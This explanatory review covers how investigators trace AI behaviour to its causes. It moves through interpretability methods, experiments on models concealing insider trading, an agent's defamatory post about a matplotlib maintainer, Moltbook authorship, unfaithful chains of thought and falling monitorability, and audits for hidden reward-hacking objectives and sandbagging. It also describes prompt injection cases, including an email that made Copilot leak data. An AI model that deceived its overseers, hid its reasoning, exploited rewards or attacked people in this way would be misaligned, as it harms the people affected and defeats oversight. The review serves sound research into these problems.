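The researchers searched in two ways, both common in the field. In one, they looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that still computed XOR perfectly when everything else was removed, and then for ways to read the neurons in each circuit as logical operations. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 consistent readings each, or more than 45,000 explanations in total.

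In the other, they started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of neurons that matched the intermediate steps of each. They tested the matches by intervention, replacing the values of some neurons with values from another input and checking that the output changed exactly as the algorithm predicted. They found 159 perfect matches, with some for each algorithm, so the interventions did not show which algorithm the network used.

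As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the circuit search and from 8 to 3,700 with the algorithm search. These figures exclude networks where the search found no explanation, and they are too low for the rest because the researchers could not test every circuit. The circuit search never found exactly one explanation for a network.

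A network with a few neurons and one trivial task may be a poor guide to a language model. Results in the same paper partly support this objection, because training a network on more logical operations at once reduced the number of explanations, at least up to four operations. A language model performs a great many tasks with the same neurons. However, the researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. (This implies at least as many for the whole network only if its earlier layers also contain a valid circuit, which the researchers could not check.) They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should show why.

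Others might accept that there are many explanations but deny that this matters. Méloux and colleagues describe an exchange in which Makelov and colleagues warned that an intervention can activate a normally inactive pathway and so misrepresent how the model works. Wu and colleagues replied, among other things, that an explanation found this way can still predict and control the model. That is enough for an engineer who wants to suppress a behaviour, but less satisfactory for an investigator who has to decide whether a model refused a request because it recognised a danger or because it matched a keyword, since those explanations predict different behaviour on the next request.

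Choosing the simplest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because several circuits may be equally simple, and one extra neuron is a weak reason to reject an explanation. Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, such as requiring an explanation to account for the parts of the model it leaves out, or testing it in several independent ways. They also think there may be no criteria that always pick out one explanation.

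### Words the model could say

A newer method, the Jacobian lens, depends less on people labelling features. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, published in July 2026. It turns the activations in the middle of a model into a ranked list of words that those activations make the model more likely to say, now or later.

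To build it, the researchers measured how a small change in the activations at layer ℓ affects the final layer, and averaged the result over token positions and 1,000 prompts:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ].

Multiplying a layer's activations by J_ℓ estimates their usual effect on the final layer, and the model's own last step converts this estimate into a score for each token. Because J_ℓ is an average, the scores reflect what the activations tend to make the model say, rather than their effect in one sentence.

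When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, "soccer" appeared in the lens just before the model said it. Swapping the soccer direction for the rugby one made the model say "rugby". They then tested many such swaps, dividing a fuller representation of each concept into a part visible to the lens and a remainder. The visible part accounted for 6 to 7% of the variation in a typical concept's representation, yet swapping it put the new word among the model's top five answers 59% of the time, compared with 5% for swapping the remainder.

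This lets researchers read some intermediate steps that don't appear in the output. The lens showed "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit the biases of reward models, and "secretly" and "trick" in another disposed to write malicious code. The researchers already knew how these models had come to behave badly. Someone who found "secretly" in an unfamiliar model would have a reason to investigate, but would not know which training had produced it.

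A word's absence from the lens is much weaker evidence than its presence. The lens accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the activations, and its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers. A model can evidently use information that the lens doesn't show. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 correctly continued a passage in the past tense although "past" never appeared in the lens. The word did appear when the researchers asked the model when the events took place.

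The basic version of the lens also covers only concepts that fit into a single token. Both the lens and the graphs require the model's weights, so outside observers can use them on open models but not on Claude. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced free software for drawing the graphs, and *J-Space*, an independent article on the website Hugging Face, reproduces a small example of the lens.

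### Before and after training

To connect a mechanism with a stage of training, researchers can compare copies of a model from before and after that stage. They run both on the same prompts and calculate how much the average activation of each feature has changed:

dᵢ = mean aᵢ(after) − mean aᵢ(before).

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used this kind of comparison to find the "misaligned persona" features in models fine-tuned on bad advice. If a feature becomes much more active after fine-tuning, and suppressing it restores normal answers, that is evidence that the feature contributes to the behaviour and that fine-tuning made it do so.

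However, fine-tuning may not have created the feature, because the model may already have had it from pretraining. In that case, the comparison would identify the stage that activated the feature but not the stage that created it. To find out when the feature first appeared, an investigator would need copies of the model from earlier in training, and a company that started from somebody else's model may not have them.

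Gurnee and colleagues compared a base model with the assistant made from it. In the assistant, signs of its reactions, such as empathy or concern about safety, appeared in the lens while it was still reading the user's message. When the assistant played a character other than Claude, the lens also showed "fictional". These differences probably come from the training that turned the base model into an assistant, but that training combined many examples and rewards, and the comparison cannot separate their effects.

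The researchers got closer to a specific cause by designing the training themselves. They trained a model to state ethical principles when it was interrupted and asked to reflect, but did not directly train it to behave better. Its behaviour also improved in conversations without interruptions, where words such as "ethical" and "honest" now appeared in the lens. Most of the improvement disappeared when the researchers removed these representations, which shows that the representations affected the behaviour. The researchers also knew that the representations came from the training they had designed. People investigating a finished product can repeat the removal, but they have to reconstruct the training from whatever records remain.

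Persona vectors, a technique from 2025, can help before training starts. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains how to obtain one from a plain description of a trait, such as flattery. Software uses the description to collect answers that show the trait and answers that don't, and subtracts the average activations:

v = mean h(with the trait) − mean h(without it).

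Adding v to the activations while the model runs strengthens the trait, and subtracting it weakens the trait. Measuring how far the activations point along v gives a running estimate of how strongly the trait is present.

Developers can also use the vector to screen training data. For each example, they compare the activations for the answer in the dataset with those for the answer the model would have given on its own:

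score = [h(dataset answer) − h(own answer)] · v / ‖v‖.

A high score for flattery means the example would push the model towards flattering people more than it already does. If many examples score highly, the developer can remove them or look for their source.

The score is a prediction, so a developer would still have to train models with and without the flagged examples to confirm it. It also covers only traits that somebody has thought to describe. OpenAI could have used it to screen its data for sycophancy, but would have had no reason to check for mentions of goblins.

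### From a mechanism to its training examples

In *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (ICML 2026), Chen, Luo and Pan tried to find the training examples that build a particular mechanism. They mainly studied induction heads, parts of attention layers that continue a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Aunt Sally" and the word "Aunt" comes up again, an induction head makes "Sally" more likely as the next word.

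They adapted influence functions to score the effect on one part of the model instead of on its output. The estimated effect of giving example z extra weight is

−∇L(z)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇f,

where f measures how well the induction head does its job, and the gradients and the curvature H include only that head's weights. They calculated the scores for every example in the part of training where the heads form, using four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters.

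To check the scores, they retrained the models through this period with the same settings and data order. Removing the highest-scoring examples, at most 10% of the total, delayed or weakened the heads, and repeating these examples made the heads form sooner. Doing the same with random examples had almost no effect. Removing examples therefore worked better here than it had for abstention.

Many of the top examples were repetitive, such as XML files, LaTeX documents and strings like "AczgAczgAczg". The researchers then had a language model write programs that generated text with similar patterns. Adding this text raised the induction heads' scores by about 10 to 16% in all four models. The top examples for different heads also overlapped heavily, which suggests that these examples help the model learn copying in general, rather than affecting only one part of the network.

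Still, the XML files mostly affected how soon the induction heads formed, and the heads themselves seem to come from patterns found throughout ordinary text. The heads eventually reached similar scores with or without the top examples, and they kept developing when the researchers ignored a random 95% of the examples in the period. If a developer wanted to remove the mechanism by deleting documents, there might be no useful way to choose which ones.

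The experiment also linked the training data to a wider ability, using earlier parts of a long text to predict later ones. Models with stronger induction heads were better at this, and the strength of the heads and the ability rose or fell together when the researchers changed the training examples. This is consistent with the data affecting the heads and the heads affecting the ability, but the researchers acknowledge that something else could have affected both the heads and the ability.

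Chen and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat training for larger models, so for OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters they only read the top-ranked examples and judged that the patterns made sense. Their scores also omit indirect effects. An induction head relies on another head that keeps track of the previous token, so a training example could help the induction head by improving that other head, but the scores would not count this effect.

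The method needs a mechanism that researchers have already found and can measure, and nobody has identified a "flattery head". For fine-tuning, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) proposes a way to avoid this requirement by fitting a readable set of rules to the model's behaviour, then estimating how much each fine-tuning example shifts those rules. But if several sets of rules fit the behaviour equally well, as in the XOR network, which examples get credit may depend on which set the researchers chose.

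## Telling the system's own behaviour from what it was told or taught

When people say that an AI system did something by itself, they may only mean that nobody told it to. Anyone who controls the system can test this by changing its instructions and checking whether the behaviour persists. But people often mean that the system had an aim of its own, which is much harder to show because training produced all of the model's weights. An aim that appears whatever the instructions are may simply be the result of thorough training.

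### From a misleading answer to an aim

*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) distinguishes four things an experiment might show: that a model gave a misleading answer, that it preferred that answer, that it preferred the answer because it would mislead somebody, and that the strategy originated in the model. Each claim needs more evidence than the one before. The stronger claims are tempting because a false statement that benefits the speaker looks deliberate.

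The main example adapts an experiment by Scheurer and colleagues, in which GPT-4 played an AI investment manager. It received an insider tip, traded on it, and hid the tip from its fictional boss, although nobody had told it to lie. Shkolnikov compares this with a program that tosses two coins, one to decide whether to trade on inside information and the other whether to admit it. The program has no aim, yet a quarter of the time it trades and denies it.

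The first thing to check is whether the model scored the misleading answer higher than the true one before the software picked an answer partly at random. Shkolnikov measured this in two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. In one test, the models read an equipment log with seven warnings and answered whether it contained more than five. The usual sampling settings often ruled out the false answer. When it remained possible, the models gave it about one time in five, sometimes after scoring the true answer higher.

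The next check is whether the preference depends on the chance to mislead. In Shkolnikov's version of the trading example, a system called Alpha trades on a tip about a merger, and its manager, Amy, asks whether it had inside information. In some prompts, Amy already knew about the tip, and in others she knew only what Alpha told her. The table shows how much more the models favoured concealing the tip when she did not know, with the same amount of money at stake.

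| Wording of the question | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | 59 percentage points | 25 points |
| Negative | 8 points | 1 point |
| Average | 33 points | 13 points |

This is evidence that the chance to mislead Amy affected the answer. But if the system had a settled aim to deceive her, the effect would presumably not have shrunk so much when somebody rephrased the question.

Shkolnikov then gave Alpha the role of maximising quarterly returns. If the models were pursuing that goal, the role should have made them conceal more when concealment protected profits and less when it meant losing them. Instead, it increased concealment in both cases, by 12 and 3 points respectively for Gemma and by 9 and 4 points for Qwen. The role changed the behaviour, but apparently not by giving the models the goal it described. This result is exploratory because checks suggested that the models had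 not reliably understood which choice would cost money.

To find out where the strategy came from, Shkolnikov compared three prompts. The first gave the model only the role. The second added a reason to conceal the tip, since naming the source would reverse the trade. The third also spelled out the tactic of crediting public analysis and leaving out the source. Spelling out the tactic made Gemma favour concealment by about 48 points more than the reason alone did, and Qwen by about 24. When the models could reason before answering, the gaps were about 36 points for Gemma and 29 for Qwen. So the models did not readily work out the strategy from the reason alone. Even if they had, they could have learned it from stories about fraud in their pretraining data.

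Shkolnikov knows of no experiment that has shown a deceptive aim to be a model's own. The argument is that training and input determine what a model does, apart from chance, so an outside source can always account for its aims. By that standard, there may never be such an experiment. One could say much the same of people, since their aims also have outside sources.

For most investigations, a weaker criterion like that of the earlier stress tests for agents is more useful. A behaviour belongs to the model rather than to its instructions if the model still prefers it when its role, prompt and surrounding software change. Calling the behaviour goal-directed would also require showing that the preference depends on what the behaviour achieves. The small Qwen model kept cheating when its prompt forbade it, so by the weaker criterion the cheating was the model's own. Training caused the cheating,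 through a flaw in the grader, but an engineer would still know to repair the weights rather than the prompt.

The software around a model can make an agent look more determined than the model is. It may call the model again after each failure, return the results and stop only when a preset condition is met. Shkolnikov applies this to an incident in which AI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into systems at the company Hugging Face. The task prompt supplied the objective, and the software kept the agents going. If the persistence disappears when the software is removed, the software was responsible for it. Any persistence that remains is only weak evidence that the model is determined, because a language model keeps producing text until it generates a signal to stop.

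### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Outside observers can rarely run any of these tests. In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a small code change from the account of MJ Rathbun, an agent running on OpenClaw. The account replied with a link to a blog post that accused Shambaugh of prejudice (Willison, 2026).

Shambaugh investigated and published the results on his blog, The Shamblog, in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the attack appeared eight hours into that period. He considers this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. It is good evidence that software was running the account, but a person could still have sent the agent a single message telling it to hit back.

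The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reported that the agent's operator came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a social experiment. In the statement that The Shamblog reproduces, the operator denies ordering the attack or reading it before publication, and says they sent only short messages such as "you respond, dont ask me". Nobody has verified this account. In a crucial but garbled passage, the operator also claims to have told the agent "what to say or how to respond", though from the context they probably meant the opposite.

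The operator also shared the file that defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to stand down, but also not to be an asshole. Some lines contain spelling mistakes and read like a person's writing, while others read like a model's. OpenClaw's standard file invites an agent to edit its own personality, and the operator does not know when the line about not standing down appeared. The agent may therefore have written some of the instructions that seem to explain the attack, perhaps after reading other agents' posts.

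Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person was pretending to be an AI. These are the estimates of one well-informed person, who was also the target. If he is right, no one asked for the attack, but the file had primed the agent to be combative. In the terms of the earlier forensic study of OpenClaw, the attack would then probably be an action derived from an ambiguous instruction.

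A proper test would give the same model the same file and the same rejection many times, with and without the line about not standing down. But the operator had switched between models from several providers, so that no company could see everything the agent did. The AI Incident Database lists both the deployer and the language model as unknown. Without the logs and earlier versions of the file, nobody can run this test.

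### Who was posting on Moltbook

Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, raised the same question on a much larger scale. Within days, its users appeared to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion about crustaceans and writing manifestos against humanity. Many people thought this showed what agents do when left alone.

The security company Wiz soon found the site's database open to anyone. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, about 17,000 people owned the site's 1.5 million registered agents, and the site had no way to check whether an agent was an AI. A person could post as an agent by sending a simple request. Wiz concluded that the site was largely people operating fleets of bots. But the number of owners doesn't show who decided what to post, because someone with 88 agents, about the average, could dictate every word or leave them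 all running unattended.

*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that observers can never tell whether an agent wrote an individual post by itself or because its operator told it to. The operator could have privately requested anything the agent might write by itself. The text, timing and replies are therefore compatible with both explanations, and better detection software would not help.

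That both explanations are possible does not make them equally likely. If D means that a person directed the post and A that the agent wrote it unprompted, then

P(D | post) / P(A | post) = [P(post | D) / P(post | A)] × [P(D) / P(A)].

The argument shows only that P(post | D) is never zero. For an ordinary post, the first ratio on the right is probably close to 1, so the post is almost no evidence either way. The ratio can be much smaller if an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could have typed an instruction. Zerhoudi and colleagues accept this exception and add that a slow response proves nothing. They also point out that their argument would be somewhat weaker if platforms disclosed the agents' system prompts.

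Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, is more optimistic and tried to separate the two kinds of activity by their rhythm. OpenClaw agents wake up on a schedule, typically every four hours or more, to check the site and decide whether to post. People intervene at irregular times. Li therefore calculated each account's coefficient of variation,

CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (average gap).

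Li measured how irregularly each account posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.18, while gaps of 0.5, 11, 0.5 and 4 hours have the same average but give about 1.07. Li counted accounts below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous by this measure, 54.8% were human-influenced and the rest were unclear. The remaining accounts, 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

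The measure can misclassify agents in both directions. If an unattended agent wakes every four hours and posts with probability p each time, its coefficient of variation is √(1 − p). An agent that posts half the time therefore scores 0.71 and does not count as autonomous. Only agents that post more than three quarters of the time score below the 0.5 cutoff. An operator could also schedule instructions at regular intervals, which would make a directed agent look unattended.

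Li had no accounts known to be autonomous or directed to test the method on, and relied mainly on a shutdown that followed the security breach. When the site came back, every owner had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the accounts that posted were irregular ones, which Li takes as confirmation that people were behind them. Elsewhere, Li reports that the share of regular accounts jumped to 47.9% in the days after the restart, and attributes this to scheduled agents needing no reconnection and returning before people did. The two explanations contradict each other. Li also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are almost 68 hours apart.

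The shutdown can distort the measure. An agent that posted exactly every four hours for a fortnight would score above 1 if the shutdown were counted as one of its gaps, so the calculation has to leave that gap out.

Li's most widely noticed conclusion is that people were behind the posts that made Moltbook famous. The paper traced six viral themes to the first account that mentioned each. Three of those accounts had irregular timing, one was in between, and two could not be classified from their timing. None was clearly autonomous, but only 15.3% of classified accounts were, so four classified accounts picked at random would include none about half the time. The paper has better evidence for one theme, the agents' frequent mentions of "my human", because the site's own instructions had suggested that they share how they had helped their human.

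Shambaugh cites Li's study as evidence that people posing as bots produced about 54% of activity on Moltbook. Li's figure is a share of classified accounts, not of activity, and it includes agents that a person prompted only occasionally.

Even with 61 days of data and more than two million posts, *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) cannot tell which agents were autonomous, which were directed by a person and which were operated by one. *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026) describes Moltbook as populated exclusively by autonomous agents, but that is in doubt.

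Even a complete set of personality files might not be enough to explain an agent's behaviour. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that an agent's human creator determines its beliefs and topics through these files, though some operators leave more latitude than others. But *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that they matched their declared personalities only weakly, and less so the more they interacted. They also posted more after receiving many upvotes. An agent may therefore behave in ways that its operator didn't write down and that its model wouldn't have favoured in a different setting.

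### Whether written reasoning reveals the cause

Many current models write a chain of thought before they answer, and this is a natural place to look for the reason behind a behaviour. A chain of thought is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Researchers can test this by introducing a known influence on the answer and checking whether the chain of thought reflects it.

The best-known test comes from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When a model switched to the hinted option, probably because of the hint, the researchers checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of such cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The researchers also trained models on tasks where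 a hint pointed to a wrong answer that earned a reward. The models learned to follow the hint almost every time, but in most of these tasks they mentioned it less than 2% of the time.

These rates make silence weak evidence. Suppose that a hint is equally likely to have caused an answer or not, that the reasoning mentions the hint in 25% of the cases where it did, and that it never does otherwise. If the reasoning doesn't mention it, the probability that the hint was the cause falls only from 50% to about 43%:

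(0.5 × 0.75) / (0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.43.

Under these assumptions, if the reasoning mentions the hint, the hint was certainly the cause. An investigator should therefore give much more weight to a mention of the hint than to its absence.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, argued in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the low rates at which models mention the hints they use make chains of thought look less useful than they are. A model can follow a simple hint without writing anything down. When METR made the hints complicated enough to take several steps to use, the models almost always wrote those steps out. The argument seems sound for long plans, such as an agent working out how to get into a server. It applies less well to a tendency like flattery, which can influence an answer without any intermediate steps.

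Researchers have since tested many more open models. *Lie to Me* (2026) notes that earlier studies covered mostly proprietary models or a single open family. It also cites findings that unfaithful chains tend to be longer and that training for consistent reasoning can narrow the gap between stated and actual reasons. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) examined 15 open models with between 4 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters, and faithfulness depended on where and how the prompt delivered the cue. A single faithfulness rate for a model can therefore be misleading. The rate may also depend on the software that decides whether a chain mentions the cue, a problem examined in a paper cited in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026).

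Chains of thought may also be getting less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *Safety overview* for GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) acknowledged that the model's monitorability, meaning how well others can detect misbehaviour by reading its reasoning, was lower than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the company's more detailed report as calling this a "substantial decrease". Most of the evidence came from tests in which OpenAI had told the model to avoid detection, so that aim came from the prompt. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

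OpenAI still monitors Astra's chains of thought and says keeping them monitorable is a core goal of its research. It also concludes that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its written reasoning. Interpretability methods that examine a model's internals are one possibility, since they don't depend on what the model writes.

### Asking a model about itself

A model at least writes its chain of thought before its answer. If somebody asks it afterwards why it did something, the question becomes part of the input, and the model may invent a reason that fits.

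Shkolnikov showed how this can happen with a guessing game. The prompt told a model to choose secretly one of ten numbered options and to reply only "DONE". Every run then contained exactly the same text, so the model was in the same state each time, and no run could contain a choice that the others lacked. When asked later which option it had chosen, the model still named one, and its answers were spread across all ten. When the prompt supplied a secret choice, the model gave that option about 99.9% of its answer probability. Models can thus report both real choices and ones that never existed, and the two kinds of report look alike.

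The model's explanations worked in the same way. Once a choice had entered the conversation, the model gave reasons that fitted it, whether or not those reasons had produced it. MJ Rathbun's account of its behaviour deserves the same caution. In a comment quoted by The Shamblog, the agent said its operator had told it only after the attack not to waste effort arguing with maintainers. It also said it had deployed itself and given itself this guidance. Shambaugh found the comment confused and advised against putting much weight on it.

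Experiments on introspection test whether a model's reports about itself depend on its internal state. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2025), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic added the activation pattern for a concept to a model during an unrelated conversation, then asked whether it noticed an unusual thought. Under the best conditions, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed and named the concept about 20% of the time. In another test, Lindsey forced an out-of-place word into a model's answer and asked whether the word was intended. The model usually called it an accident, but was more likely to accept it as intended if he had also added the matching concept to the model's earlier activations.

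The second result bears directly on whether a behaviour is the model's own, because the model's answer depended partly on its earlier internal state. But such an answer can easily be wrong, as it was in this experiment, where Lindsey had inserted both the word and the apparent intention.

Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, proposes two conditions for treating a model's statement about itself as evidence. The statement must be about the system that produced it, and the state it reports must have helped cause the statement. When a character in a story says "I am afraid", the statement fails the first condition because "I" doesn't refer to the author. When a model says it isn't conscious because it was trained to say so, the statement fails the second. Lindsey's experiments with injected concepts in effect test the second condition, and the best-performing model met it only occasionally.

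To find out where statements about consciousness come from, Šekrst followed them through the training of small Pythia and OLMo 2 models. The study used 66 copies saved during pretraining, three later stages of OLMo 2 and about 90,000 pieces of generated text. It also counted the relevant phrases in the training data. Standard denials of consciousness were almost completely absent from the pretraining data but common in the much smaller set of sample dialogues used for fine-tuning. Fine-tuning made it normal for the model to speak as an AI, and a later stage, which taught it which answers people preferred, suppressed claims to be conscious.

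The resulting habit depended heavily on how the prompt was presented. The finished model described a typical human day when asked for its own diary, but produced AI-style entries in 12 of 25 cases when asked to write as a fictional AI. The hidden formatting that marks whose turn it is to speak had the strongest influence. Without it, most of the trained self-description disappeared and the model behaved much more like the base model.

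Šekrst concludes that a trained denial of consciousness is no better evidence than a trained claim to be conscious. A company that quotes its chatbot's denial is quoting its own fine-tuning data, or something close to it. The same reasoning applies when a chatbot says it has no goals or would never deceive anyone, if its training included such sentences.

The largest model in the study had only 1.4 billion parameters, and the results may not hold for much larger ones with more elaborate training. Šekrst suggests that a model would count against the conclusion if its statements about itself stayed the same however people framed the question, and if that consistency was not a product of training. Checking the second condition would require the training data and saved copies of the model from each stage.

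## What investigators can establish with different access

Researchers can put the same question to a model a thousand times, but because an incident happens only once, investigators have to rely on the surviving records they are allowed to see. The company that trained the model, the company that deployed it and a regulator may reach different conclusions about the same event because they have access to different records.

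### One incident, three investigations

Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate this with an invented case. A financial advisory firm gives its clients an AI assistant that runs on another company's model. The assistant has a system prompt, a store of documents to search, each client's history, and a tool for making transactions, subject to certain checks. Over several weeks, it starts to steer clients towards a fraudulent product and eventually makes a transaction that nobody authorised.

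Somebody may have planted bad examples in the fine-tuning data or a false entry in the document store. The assistant may have followed instructions hidden in a text it read, which is called prompt injection. The provider may have updated the model, or the checks on transactions may have been too weak. The model may also have given harmful advice without any attack on the system. The table shows which of these causes each investigator could test with the evidence they hold.

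| Possible cause | The firm (grey-box) | The provider (white-box) | The regulator (black-box) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted fine-tuning examples | Cannot inspect them | Can find them and test their effect | Cannot distinguish them from other causes |
| False entry in the document store | Can replay conversations with and without it | Needs the firm's copy of the store | Needs the firm's copy of the store |
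| Prompt injection | Can look for the instructions in its logs | Needs the firm's logs | Needs the firm's logs |
| Model update | May notice that the behaviour began on a certain date | Can compare the two versions | May learn only that the version has changed |
| Weak transaction checks | Can inspect the checks and their logs | Needs the firm's records | Needs the firm's records |

In the story, the firm reports with medium confidence that the suspicious entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own, and that the transaction checks ran as configured. The entry might still contribute to the behaviour in a model that the planted examples had already changed, and the checks might have been configured badly.

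The provider uses training data attribution to link the behaviour to planted fine-tuning examples, and reports this with high confidence. That confidence seems too high, because deleting the highest-scoring examples has often failed to change a model's behaviour. Dehghantanha and Homayoun themselves advise treating such scores as indicators, not automatic proof. The provider could strengthen its case by repeating the fine-tuning without those examples. Its finding is easier to believe because it counts against the provider. If the provider had reported that its data was clean, nobody else could have checked.

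The regulator starts with the reported outputs and whatever the firm hands over. It studies a surrogate, a substitute model that imitates the original's answers, and shows that the harmful advice was systematic. But the surrogate would be much the same whether the original's answers came from the document store or the weights, so the regulator reports only low confidence about where the advice came from.

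Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that a joint report grade each claim separately, according to the access used to support it. They call their procedure a first scaffold and have not tested it on a collection of real investigations.

### Evidence that disappears

Investigators should collect the shortest-lived evidence first, even if more durable evidence would explain more. The model's intermediate calculations and its context window disappear first, then the traffic between an agent and its tools, then the working memory of the software that runs the agent. Logs last longer, but only until the company deletes them.

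Developers may keep logs only briefly. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, report that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a violation of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also offered approved customers agreements to store nothing by default. If the financial assistant had misbehaved for six weeks before anybody complained, a 30-day log would no longer show how the misbehaviour began. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for a set period, and for longer when an investigation needs them or when the agent makes financial decisions or purchases.

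Ezell and colleagues also identify which records can reveal which causes. A log of everything the model read can reveal a prompt injection, while a developer's change log can show whether an update came just before the problem began. In 2025, for example, researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential information. The public reports describe the flaw but do not establish whether Copilot mistook the instructions for the user's own or identified them as malicious and complied anyway. To find out, Ezell and colleagues would want the email, the intermediate prompts and the model's written reasoning.

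An investigator can also try to replay the conversation. Suppose the financial assistant recommended the fraudulent product in 2% of similar conversations. The probability that n replays all miss the behaviour is

(1 − 0.02)ⁿ,

which is about 13% for 100 replays and 0.2% for 300. Randomness alone is therefore a manageable problem, since the investigator can keep going. But if the provider has meanwhile replaced the model, all 300 replays measure the new model's behaviour, and further replays reveal nothing about the old one. The provider may not have announced the change, and both versions may have the same name.

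Dehghantanha and Homayoun call for model version attestation, a timestamped and verifiable record that links a response to the exact model, settings and retrieved documents behind it. Part of the technique already exists in hashing, which calculates a short code from a file. Any change to the file almost certainly changes the code. If a provider signed a hash of its weights when it deployed them, an investigator could later check whether a preserved copy was the same. The provider would still have to preserve that copy and let somebody run it, and the investigator would need some assurance that those weights had produced the response.

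### Searching for a hidden objective

In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic describe training a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the reward models that scored it, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was. The three teams that had the weights and the training data found it. The fourth team, which could only send the model prompts and read its replies, did not.

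This is suggestive, but only one team had limited access, and another might have succeeded with it. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success doesn't show which mattered more. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were deliberately performing badly on tests, which supports the general result.

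People who already know the answer cannot play such a game again. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) therefore used an AI agent to investigate 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had been trained not to admit it. The agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, and an investigation succeeded if any of the agent's ten final guesses was right.

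With an ordinary chat interface, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It gave the model text to continue without conversation formatting, and used a second model to write many varied openings. Two similar tools, one that made the model write the user's next message and one that supplied the first words of the model's answer, reached 53.2% and 51.6%. When the agent had to write its own prompts for these tools, it did no better than with chat alone.

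Tools that read or changed the model's activations helped less. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models and lowered it slightly on the hardest. The apparent conflict with the 2025 game may arise because the training data, which the agent in AuditBench never had, helped the successful teams more than the weights did. People may also have used the weights better than this agent could, since Sheshadri and colleagues found that it often had relevant evidence but failed to draw the right conclusion.

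Success also depended on how the model had been trained. Averaged over all the tools, the success rate was 51.3% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confessing, and 22.2% for models that had learned it from example conversations and had the stronger training. A real investigator would not know in advance which kind of model they had. Planted behaviours may be easier to find than ones that arise by accident, because narrow fine-tuning changes only a small part of what a model represents.

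Finding a behaviour does not usually reveal its cause, but one agent's investigation came close. The agent examined models that gave Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback and treated everyone else normally. When it had such a model write users' messages, the model invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, much like the users in its training data. The agent then identified the favouritism in 14 or 15 of 16 runs. An outsider might sometimes recover a hint of the training data this way, although an ordinary chat window doesn't have the necessary tools.

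Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, found that the value of access depends on the question. They trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied how much of a model's internals each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. One task was to estimate how differently a classifier treated two groups:

Δ = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|.

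More queries and larger auditors helped more here than deeper access did, which makes sense because Δ depends only on outputs. For example, if a model approves about half of each group, comparing 50 people from each gives a standard error of about 10 percentage points for the difference in approval rates. Comparing 5,000 from each reduces it to about 1 point.

In another task, the developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internal layers was decisive for catching this. When auditors tried to detect lies by four large language models, seeing one internal layer helped greatly, but seeing more added little. An outsider can therefore establish fairly easily that a system treats two groups differently, but may need to see inside the model to detect tampering by its developer. The first two tasks used only small classifiers, so the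 benefit of internal access may differ for larger systems.

### Grok and the system prompt

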